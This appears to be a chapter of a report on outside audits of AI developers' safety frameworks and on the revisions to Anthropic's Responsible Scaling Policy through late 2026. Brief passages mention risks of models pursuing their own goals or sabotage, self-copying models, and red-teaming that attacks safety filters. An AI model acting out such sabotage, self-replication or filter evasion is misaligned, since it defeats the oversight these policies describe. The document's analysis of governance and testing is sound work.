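If a company openly weakens its promise, decoupling is unlikely to be the explanation, because a company that ignored its own text would have little reason to change it. This inference is weaker once a law punishes companies for violating their own frameworks, because a company may then avoid a fine by rewriting a promise it never kept. Comparing versions of a document will not settle whether decoupling occurred. Zhu measured how many revisions AI developers leave unmentioned but draws no conclusion about their intentions.

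## Audits of AI developers' commitments

Outside researchers have published four audits of AI developers' commitments since August 2025. They examined whether developers disclose changes to their safety frameworks, whether there is evidence that companies acted on the promises they made to the White House in 2023, and how good the frameworks and the companies' wider safety practices are.

### Counting silent changes

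In September 2026 Zhu measured how much of a framework revision a reader could learn about from the developer's own description. He collected every public version of the framework from each of the twelve developers that have one, then traced the commitments through 12 pairs of consecutive versions. Four pairs came from xAI, two each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver.

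Zhu defines a commitment as any statement in which the developer commits itself to a practice, however weakly. "We test every model" counts as a firm promise even without the word "will", because describing a practice in the present tense in a policy presents it as a standing rule. The 12 pairs contain 710 commitment instances, including those that appear only in the later version.

Under Zhu's rules, a commitment counts as weakened if a revision makes it stricter in one way and looser in another. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is a material change, because the commitment covered everything on the list, but dropping one from a list that begins with "for example" is not, because the general rule still stands.

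For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. There are three possible answers:

- The change is announced if the reader would learn both things. Meta's framework used to require the company not to release a high-risk model, and now allows release with sufficient safeguards. Meta's changelog states this.
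- It is partially announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not how it changed. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence", which does not tell the reader that the reviews became less frequent.
- It is silent if the account doesn't mention even the group. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. Only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation remains, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions the change.

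The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. If *M* is the number of material changes, *S* the number that are silent and *P* the number that are partially announced, the strict rate is (*S* + *P*)/*M* and the lenient rate is *S*/*M*. Microsoft's entry counts as a failure to disclose only under the strict rate.

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

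Anthropic's revision of its policy from version 2.2 to version 3.0 was the largest Zhu traced, with 86 material changes. Of these, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 added one.

| | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 28 | Anthropic dropped a promise to delete a model's weights in some circumstances. |
| Partially announced | 31 | Anthropic dropped a rule that a large enough jump in a model's capability triggers a full assessment. Its announcement gave a new schedule for risk reports but did not mention the old trigger. |
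| Silent | 27 | Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. |

The strict rate is therefore (27 + 31)/86, or 67 percent, and the lenient rate is 27/86, or 31 percent.

Anthropic's account of the revision was more than 14,000 words long and explained in detail why the company had loosened its unilateral commitments, but Zhu found only three separately listed items in it. Readers could easily find out whether Anthropic still promised to pause on its own, but anyone who had relied on a less prominent promise would have had to compare the two versions line by line.

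Anthropic has published redlines (copies with every change marked) for five of its other revisions. Zhu traced the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that its redline showed all five material changes, while the two accompanying written summaries fully identified only three. A redline of version 3.0 would have shown every change, but it might have been very hard to read because that version differed so much from its predecessor. A redline also doesn't distinguish important changes from minor ones.

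### The pooled results

Eight of the 12 pairs came with an account of the revision, and they contain 392 material changes. Of these, 252 (64 percent) are silent on the strict reading and 118 (30 percent) on the lenient reading. The strict rates for individual revisions ranged from 48 percent for Google DeepMind's latest to 86 percent for Microsoft's. These figures exclude the least open revisions, xAI's four, for which the company published no account, and the most open, Anthropic's five redlined ones.

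The rates also depend on how finely Zhu divides the text. If a developer states in its changelog only that a section on safeguards has changed, and Zhu divides that section into ten commitments, all ten may count as poorly described. When he counted whole sections instead of commitments, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

Longer accounts were hardly more informative. Accounts that listed more items separately tended to have lower strict rates, but eight revisions are too few to be sure of this. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions before that date and 67 percent for the five after it, which shows no sign of improvement, but the sample is too small to show whether the law has helped. Zhu proposes a legal duty to list every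 material change.

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of them, or 75 percent, weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. This figure excludes the 173 commitments that developers added, because a new commitment has no earlier version to compare with. Including them lowers the share to 230 of 479, or about 48 percent. A third of the additions came from a single revision by Meta.

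The 75 percent figure is the relevant one for somebody who relied on a promise and hears that the developer has changed it. But many commitments did not change materially. Of the roughly 540 commitments in the earlier versions, about 43 percent ended up weaker after a revision. These percentages don't show whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because Zhu counts every commitment equally, so a new statement that a company may consult experts would offset the loss of a promise to pause.

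Developers were also less open about weakenings than strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings (130 of 187) and 52 percent of strengthenings (28 of 54) were silent, and the share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient reading, the shares were nearly equal, at 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings. Developers were therefore about as likely to leave out a strengthening altogether as a weakening, but they described weakenings more vaguely.

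Google DeepMind's framework, for example, had set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and illustrated it with double the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The next version dropped the figure and the dates and referred only to "historical rates". The company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu thinks the general pattern fits decoupling, but also suggests that the people who write changelogs may be keener to talk about the improvements they worked on. The lenient figures make this innocent explanation easier to believe.

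These rates exclude some changes because the developer replaced a file without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, most of which were harmless. In one, in early 2025, Meta narrowed its framework to models that exceed the most capable ones. It had previously also covered models that match them.

### Who did the coding

The main weakness of Zhu's study is that language models did much of the coding and no other person checked it independently. A Claude model coded all 710 commitment instances, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually. He had the same model repeat the coding three times, re-examined 249 instances where the results disagreed, and had the model code those again without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50.

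Agreement among these models shows that they apply the rules consistently, but they could all misread a passage in the same way. Zhu wrote the rules, knew what he expected to find and settled the disagreements. Anthropic, which makes Claude, accounts for 165 of the 392 changes behind the main results, and Zhu reports no test of whether the models treated their own maker differently.

The models agreed well on whether a commitment had changed materially and in which direction, but less well on how fully the developer had announced the change. On that question, the two other Claude models' agreement with Zhu's final answers was about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even a tentative conclusion.

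This affects the lenient rate much more than the strict one. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent, while the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent. It is fairly safe to conclude that developers failed to describe most changes clearly, but much less certain how many they failed to mention at all. Zhu has published the passages and the codes, so another researcher could check them by hand. The same figures for other industries would also help, since nobody knows whether banks or airlines describe changes to their policies any better.

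### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and help people recognise AI-generated sound and images. The White House did not set up a system for checking whether they kept these commitments.

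Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to answer that question from public documents. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they split the commitment on model weights into three: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed in 76 percent of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

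The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cut-off, scored 13 percent. Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92 percent, partly because those that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. The seven companies that do make them averaged 84 percent. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

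A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so these scores don't measure compliance. The companies promised to protect their weights but not to tell the public how. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything.

The 17 percent represents 8 points out of a possible 48 (three indicators for each of 16 companies). If the company had the protection but did not disclose it in half of the 40 cases scored as zero, the companies would have met 28 of the 48 indicators, or 58 percent. Wang and colleagues cannot distinguish this situation from one in which all 40 zeros are real failures. Some of the zeros also belong to companies that hardly develop models of their own.

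The scores can also be too high. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies got a point for reporting what their models can do, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers. A full score would therefore not show that the promises had changed a company's behaviour.

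The wording of the promises makes compliance even harder to judge. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4. Read literally, it required very little of a company that never built such a model. Wang and colleagues scored each company's main model regardless, so their scores give more information about the companies but are weaker evidence of whether they broke their promises. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show compliance, and suggest that companies could report after six months on what they have done.

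### Grading the frameworks

A framework can also be poor even if the company follows it exactly. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, first published their assessment of the twelve frameworks in December 2025. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

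These scores are low partly because they measure AI companies against practices that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop. A better comparison is with what AI companies already promise. A company that adopted the best-scoring provision for each criterion from the twelve frameworks would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was largest for governance, where the best provisions would total 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. Companies could borrow governance arrangements such as risk committees and internal audits from banking, but methods for estimating the risk from a new AI model are much less developed.

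Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could check. Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for kinds of danger they had not already listed. Most used discretionary language about pausing, and several judged risk relative to what competitors were doing. Companies that judge risk this way can lower their standards when a competitor does, without breaking any promise.

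SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24 percent. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotation and reasoning behind each mark, so readers can check whether they were too generous. Anthropic's mark is for version 2.2 of its policy, so it doesn't reflect the changes made in February 2026.

Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI's framework promised to share test results, but the company released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing its tests. A company can therefore get credit for a promise it has not kept.

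### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades companies on more than their documents. The institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. The evidence came from public sources and a questionnaire, and covered 37 indicators such as whistleblower protections and test results. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

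Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers also found "moving goalposts" at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels.

The Future of Life Institute's neutrality is open to question. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and its panel includes several prominent people who share its concerns. The institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Each reviewer also decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. Readers therefore can't tell how much a company's C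 or F depends on a few strict reviewers.

This objection is much weaker against the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can compare the documents. Zhu confirms that Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitments and that Meta replaced a ban on releasing high-risk models with conditional permission. He also reports that OpenAI may now adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had begun to let the risk from competitors' models influence its release decisions. All four companies therefore weakened their commitments, although the changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind concern safeguards and release decisions more than a promise to stop development.

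Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, since their customers choose the safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has still not published the safety framework it agreed at the Seoul summit to write. Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the questionnaire, so their grades may partly reflect missing information.

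### Where the audits agree

The table compares the companies that appear in at least two of the audits and lead in model size or capability. Higher values are better in the first three columns but worse in the last, which combines each company's revisions.

| | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) | Strict silent revision rate (Zhu) |
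|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 83% | 34% | C+ | 62%, leaving out redlined revisions |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C | 57% |
| Google | 80% | 20% | C | 63% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ | 67% |
| Microsoft | 83% | 18% | Not graded | 86% |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F | No accounts published |

Anthropic ranks first or ties for first in each of the first three columns, and OpenAI ties with it or is just behind. These results only partly confirm one another, because all three audits reward companies for publishing information, whether or not those companies are more careful in practice. Microsoft's standing varied with what each audit measured. It scored as well as anyone on the White House commitments, but its framework scored only at the median, and its description of its revision was the worst among the companies that described one.

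The audits agree more convincingly that the commitments are worded too vaguely. Wang and colleagues found the White House text too vague to score without inventing their own criteria. The Future of Life Institute told Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their danger thresholds measurable, and Stelling and colleagues made a similar criticism of all twelve frameworks. Zhu found that some developers had made their commitments vaguer. xAI, for example, had said it would release a model only if the model gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a particular test. In June 2026 it replaced this very lenient limit with a general statement that it would judge whether the risk was acceptable.

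All four also worked without independent checks on what happens inside the companies. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention internal audits of AI risk. G42 promised an annual outside audit of its compliance. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised a review about once a year, but the reviewers would check only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether its decisions about risk were sound.

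## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version by version

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The policy included a pause commitment for nearly two and a half years, until Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026. The company still paused or delayed some of its work that summer and again in November.

The table follows the company's promises to pause and to protect its model weights from theft.

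| Version | Date | Pausing | Security of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if safeguards aren't ready, except in an "extreme emergency" | Defines two levels of protection and leaves higher ones open |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Same promise, but a careless rival can release Anthropic from it | Replaces detailed controls with general standards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No announced change | Clarifies when stricter protection applies |
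| 2.2 | May 2025 | No announced change | No longer requires protection against sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Delay only with a significant lead, or if all close rivals are careful | Keeps existing protection; protection against states becomes a recommendation |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Adds that Anthropic may pause in other cases | No announced change |
| 3.2 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Redefines the threshold behind the promises to delay | No announced change |

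### The promise of 2023

Anthropic organised the policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more capable. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, help people with modest skills and funds make chemical or biological weapons. It required better filters against misuse and better protection against theft. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about such models.

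If a model reached the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. Version 1.0 had only one exception that concerned competitors, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a "clearly bad actor" was moving so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to prevent it.

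In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped the first version would force its own staff to get safeguards ready in time and that rivals would copy the policy. It had also hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Anthropic already expected it might be unable to meet the highest levels alone, and hoped governments would be helping by the time those levels applied.

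Anthropic reviewed its first year under the first version and found four shortfalls, which it lists on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one field were not designed to show the promised sixfold buffer in scale between a model and the danger threshold. Anthropic also changed a test in a way that the policy arguably did not permit. It judged that none of this had created much risk, which is plausible. But it responded to two of the four shortfalls by relaxing the rule. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed buffer, explaining that nobody could yet measure one reliably.

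### A wider escape clause

In its changelog for version 2.0, Anthropic said it was keeping its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. However, it widened the exception in a footnote. According to Williams and Freund, it was now enough for another developer to "pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

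The new exception required only a careless competitor, which is far more likely than the reckless bad actor and imminent catastrophe that the old one required. The changelog reprinted in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the eleven changes that the company considered most notable, and the wider exception is not among them. Judging by that list, Anthropic revised the condition that mattered most to anyone relying on the pause commitment without announcing it.

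Version 2.0 also changed the response to a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. That ability would previously have required ASL-3 safeguards, but now it would only require more testing, because Anthropic had come to think the stricter safeguards unnecessary at that level. In version 2.1 the company dropped a promise to write the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below, saying that capabilities do not fall neatly into levels. That may be true, but the promise had made it harder for the company to choose a test after seeing the model to be tested.

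### Version 2.2 and the ASL-3 safeguards

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2 of the policy, and later that month it activated ASL-3 for the first time. Previously, the only insiders Anthropic did not have to defend against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees under the control of a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled engineer who decided on their own to steal the model weights.

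Anthropic argued that the weapons threat at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said these people were more likely to get around the model's filters than to obtain stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights. But a single thief could publish them and give everyone an unguarded model. The argument also doesn't rely on anything Anthropic had learned since it wrote the standard in October 2024. The timing would make sense if the company had found that standard too hard to meet, though it has not said so.

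Anthropic published a redline of the change and carried out most of what it had promised. It could not establish that its model had crossed the threshold, but it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These included classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic says that the policy prompted it to develop more accurate classifiers, and that it could meet ASL-3 at reasonable cost. This is the company's own account, but the classifiers exist, so the if-then commitment probably changed what Anthropic built.

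### What version 3.0 removed

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) begins by describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no such sentence. Holden Karnofsky, who had set out if-then commitments in the 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, led the rewrite.

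Anthropic now divides its safeguards into two lists, one of what it plans to do whatever its rivals do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". That list includes security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing the model weights, which the old ASL-4 required.

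The company also removed a threshold that its models were close to reaching. Under version 2.2, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to develop a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but said it was getting harder to be confident about that. It published a report on the risk of sabotage as a precaution. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the threshold with a much higher one, which is met only if AI doubles the pace of AI progress.

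### What it kept

The ASL-3 protections remain, and Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" them for models that could help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons. It also kept an officer responsible for the policy, a channel for anonymous complaints and a yearly outside review of whether it follows its procedures.

Some promises to delay also remain in an appendix about competitors. The first three rows of the table summarise that appendix, and the fourth describes a case the appendix does not cover.

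| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no rival soon will | To delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
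| Strong evidence shows that a rival has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| A rival is close behind and has weak safeguards, or nobody knows how good they are | No promise to delay |

The second promise is the conditional kind that can work in an assurance game, where each developer would rather hold back if the others do. But it requires strong evidence about every close rival, so one secretive rival is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The fourth row looks like the usual state of the industry.

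Both promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models, a term Anthropic for now uses only for models that could double the pace of AI progress. A model that crossed the threshold for biological weapons but could not speed up AI progress that much would not trigger either promise.

Williams and Freund point out that the escape clause had already made the old promises conditional, and that the main change is to the default. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals were careless. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals are careful or far behind. The difference matters most when outsiders know little about the rivals, because the company then keeps its default safeguards.

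### What it added

Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. The report must explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If its main argument for going ahead is that rivals' models are dangerous too, the report needs approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Williams and Freund say no other leading developer explains such decisions in a structured way or covers internal models as Anthropic does.

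Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Anthropic decides whether a report meets each condition, and it can also invite reviewers voluntarily.

The second addition is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with dates. The goals are not "hard commitments", and Anthropic grades its own progress. The company says it will "strive to avoid" lowering goals simply because it can't reach them. That would rule out the most common way of weakening a target, but Anthropic promises only to try.

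### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting the policy, and the first was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to tell whether a model is dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, partly because stronger models appear before such studies finish. A developer that is unsure whether its models are dangerous also has a weak case for asking governments and rivals to act.

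The second reason was that governments had done little. Anthropic had hoped they would respond as models became more dangerous, but found that political attention had moved to competitiveness and economic growth.

Third, the company thinks one developer cannot achieve the strictest safeguards alone. It cites a report by the research institute RAND that grades security from SL1 to SL5. SL5 is meant to stop the most capable states. RAND says this level is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

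Anthropic added that a developer that pauses alone lets the least careful companies set the pace and loses its ability to do safety research. It wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Only some of this was new to Anthropic in 2026. It had learned from experience how ambiguous the tests were, and it could not have known in 2023 how governments would respond. But it says it foresaw the difficulty of acting alone when it wrote the first version. It hoped then that help would come, but did not make its promise conditional on that help.

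The reasons also support different conclusions. Ambiguous thresholds make it harder to persuade others, but Anthropic had still applied ASL-3 as a precaution, and it could have paused as a precaution too. The RAND example is about SL5, but the security standard that Anthropic turned into a recommendation corresponds roughly to SL4. Only the argument about careless rivals counts against a promise to pause, and version 2.0 already provided for such rivals. Anthropic removed the promise before it had to show that any rival met the condition in version 2.0.

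### The incentive not to cross a threshold

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that if crossing a threshold means expensive safeguards or a pause, the company has a reason not to declare that it has crossed one, and the public may get a misleading picture of the risk.

Suppose the testers think a new model is about equally likely to be above or below the threshold. Declaring it above would stop the release for six months, while declaring it below would do the company no immediate harm, and no outsider could prove that judgement wrong. The staff could reach it without lying, by settling each doubtful point in the convenient direction, as NASA's engineers did with the damaged seals. If the only consequence of crossing the threshold is a paragraph in a risk report, the staff can more easily be frank.

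The argument is sound but incomplete. Anthropic has admitted that its February judgement on Claude Opus 4.6 was more subjective than it would like, which leaves a lot of room for such a bias. But the same argument applies to any if-then commitment with a burdensome "then", and the burdensome part is what protects people. Removing it may improve the measurement but also remove the protection. Another solution is to have someone else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, but version 3.0 leaves that decision with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. It also leaves some of the incentive to understate a model's capabilities, since declaring a model highly capable can still lead to outside review and promises to delay.

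### The charge of a broken promise

Critics have treated version 3.0 as a betrayal. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a list of complaints by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. One is that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control. Others concern its enormous spending on computing power and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged the company, such as delaying a model called Mythos, filtering biological questions very aggressively and refusing to sell to Chinese companies.

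With his list, he answers the suggestion that Anthropic cares only about money, but not the complaint about the policy. Strictly speaking, the company did not break its promise. By its own account, no model had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards, and the company had always reserved the right to revise the text. Instead, it withdrew the promise as the expensive part came closer, much as the Pentagon did with cluster munitions.

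People who relied on the pause commitment still have a grievance. The commitment was in the first sentence of version 2.2, and the escape clause was in a footnote. Williams and Freund say many readers thought the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. A researcher who joined the company in 2024 partly because of the commitment could reasonably feel misled by either the old text or the new one.

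Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to play down how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly, explain why and offer something in return. They prefer the last option because they think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. They also worried less than others about losing the pause commitment, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

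They also describe what was lost with the pause commitment. A company that broke it by releasing a dangerous model would face scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and a company that did pause would convince people that the danger was real. A risk report that calls the risk unacceptable and then defends the release would have neither effect. They add that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They say it could easily have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases its most capable models. That last criticism is hard to answer, because the difficulty of acting alone may excuse a company from promising to pause, but it doesn't prevent the company from promising how many people will work on security.

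### Four more revisions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1 it stated that it remained free to pause in cases the policy does not cover. Anthropic now says it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. This wording adds very little to what Anthropic has promised, because no outsider could show that a company had failed to consider something strongly.

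Version 3.2 modestly strengthened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted something from a public report, but it also reduces the number of employees who see the full risk reports, which used to go to all staff with regular clearance. Now at least 200 employees must receive them, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributes the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some material. Employees who have read the full text are among the few people who can object if the public version is misleading.

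Version 3.3 changed the threshold for biological weapons. The earlier threshold covered models that could "significantly help" well-supported teams to create weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The new one requires a more capable model, able to stand in for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, but it also counts less destructive weapons, those that could do about as much harm as COVID-19. It isn't obvious whether the new threshold is easier or harder to reach overall.

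Anthropic has had the most trouble with the threshold for automated AI research, which it has rewritten twice since February. Under version 3.4, a model can cross it either by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or by doubling the pace of AI progress in a way that plausibly comes from automation. In Anthropic's example, ordinary progress makes AI development nine times more effective in a year, so doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times (9 × 9).

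Under version 3.4, Anthropic also would not count the threshold as crossed if AI greatly sped up research but only offset a decline in other sources of progress. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, tools that doubled the pace would only restore it. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady overall trend may well just continue. That is reasonable, but the promises to delay depend on this threshold, so they don't apply in any case that Anthropic excludes.

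The question soon became pressing. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He did not say that the pace had doubled. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article for a Swedish news site, cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. This evidence is thin and second-hand, but if the report is right and concerns automated research, the promises to delay may now apply for the first time.

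### Roadmap goals and risk reports

Anthropic has met at least three of its roadmap goals. By 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, it had launched its "moonshot" security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Both goals were fairly easy to meet, and the first required only that the projects start, not that they succeed. The company then replaced that first goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

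The third goal was harder. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around its filters against chemical and biological weapons, and it aimed to find more substantial weaknesses than all of them together by 1 January 2027. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding when it set the goal. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) dates the goal's completion to 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The company had built an automated system to attack its own filters. Anthropic itself designed and judged the comparison between that system's results and what outsiders found in its biological weapons bounties between April and September.

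Anthropic's three successes are encouraging, but the company chose and graded the goals itself, and early results on a list like this tend to overstate progress because the easier goals get finished first. To Anthropic's credit, it keeps an archive of goals it has completed or substantially changed, with the original wording and date, so readers can find out if a goal disappears, as many emissions targets did.

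Anthropic has also roughly kept to its schedule for risk reports, publishing one with version 3.0 and another in August 2026. The contents page of the August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a section on what could be wrong with its analysis, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. According to thezvi, METR questioned the methods of one of the reports but agreed that the risk was low.

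### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. He compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff.

The evaluators were in place about a month later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announces that a team from METR had started. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't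 veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material.

Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic apparently gave up much of that control in METR's case, but its other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is at an early stage of its work as an evaluator.

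In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praised the commitment but judged that it had "not entirely survived contact with reality", because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Amodei had promised that evaluators would help to assess how models are trained as well as the finished product, so their lack of access to model architecture supports Mowshowitz's judgment. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, though it excludes any that own shares in it. Still, six outsiders now have internal access and the right to publish. This is a large improvement on the situation described in every previous audit of AI developers, when nobody outside could check what went on inside. The evaluators can't hold Anthropic to a pause commitment that it withdrew seven months before inviting them in.

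### Pausing without a promise

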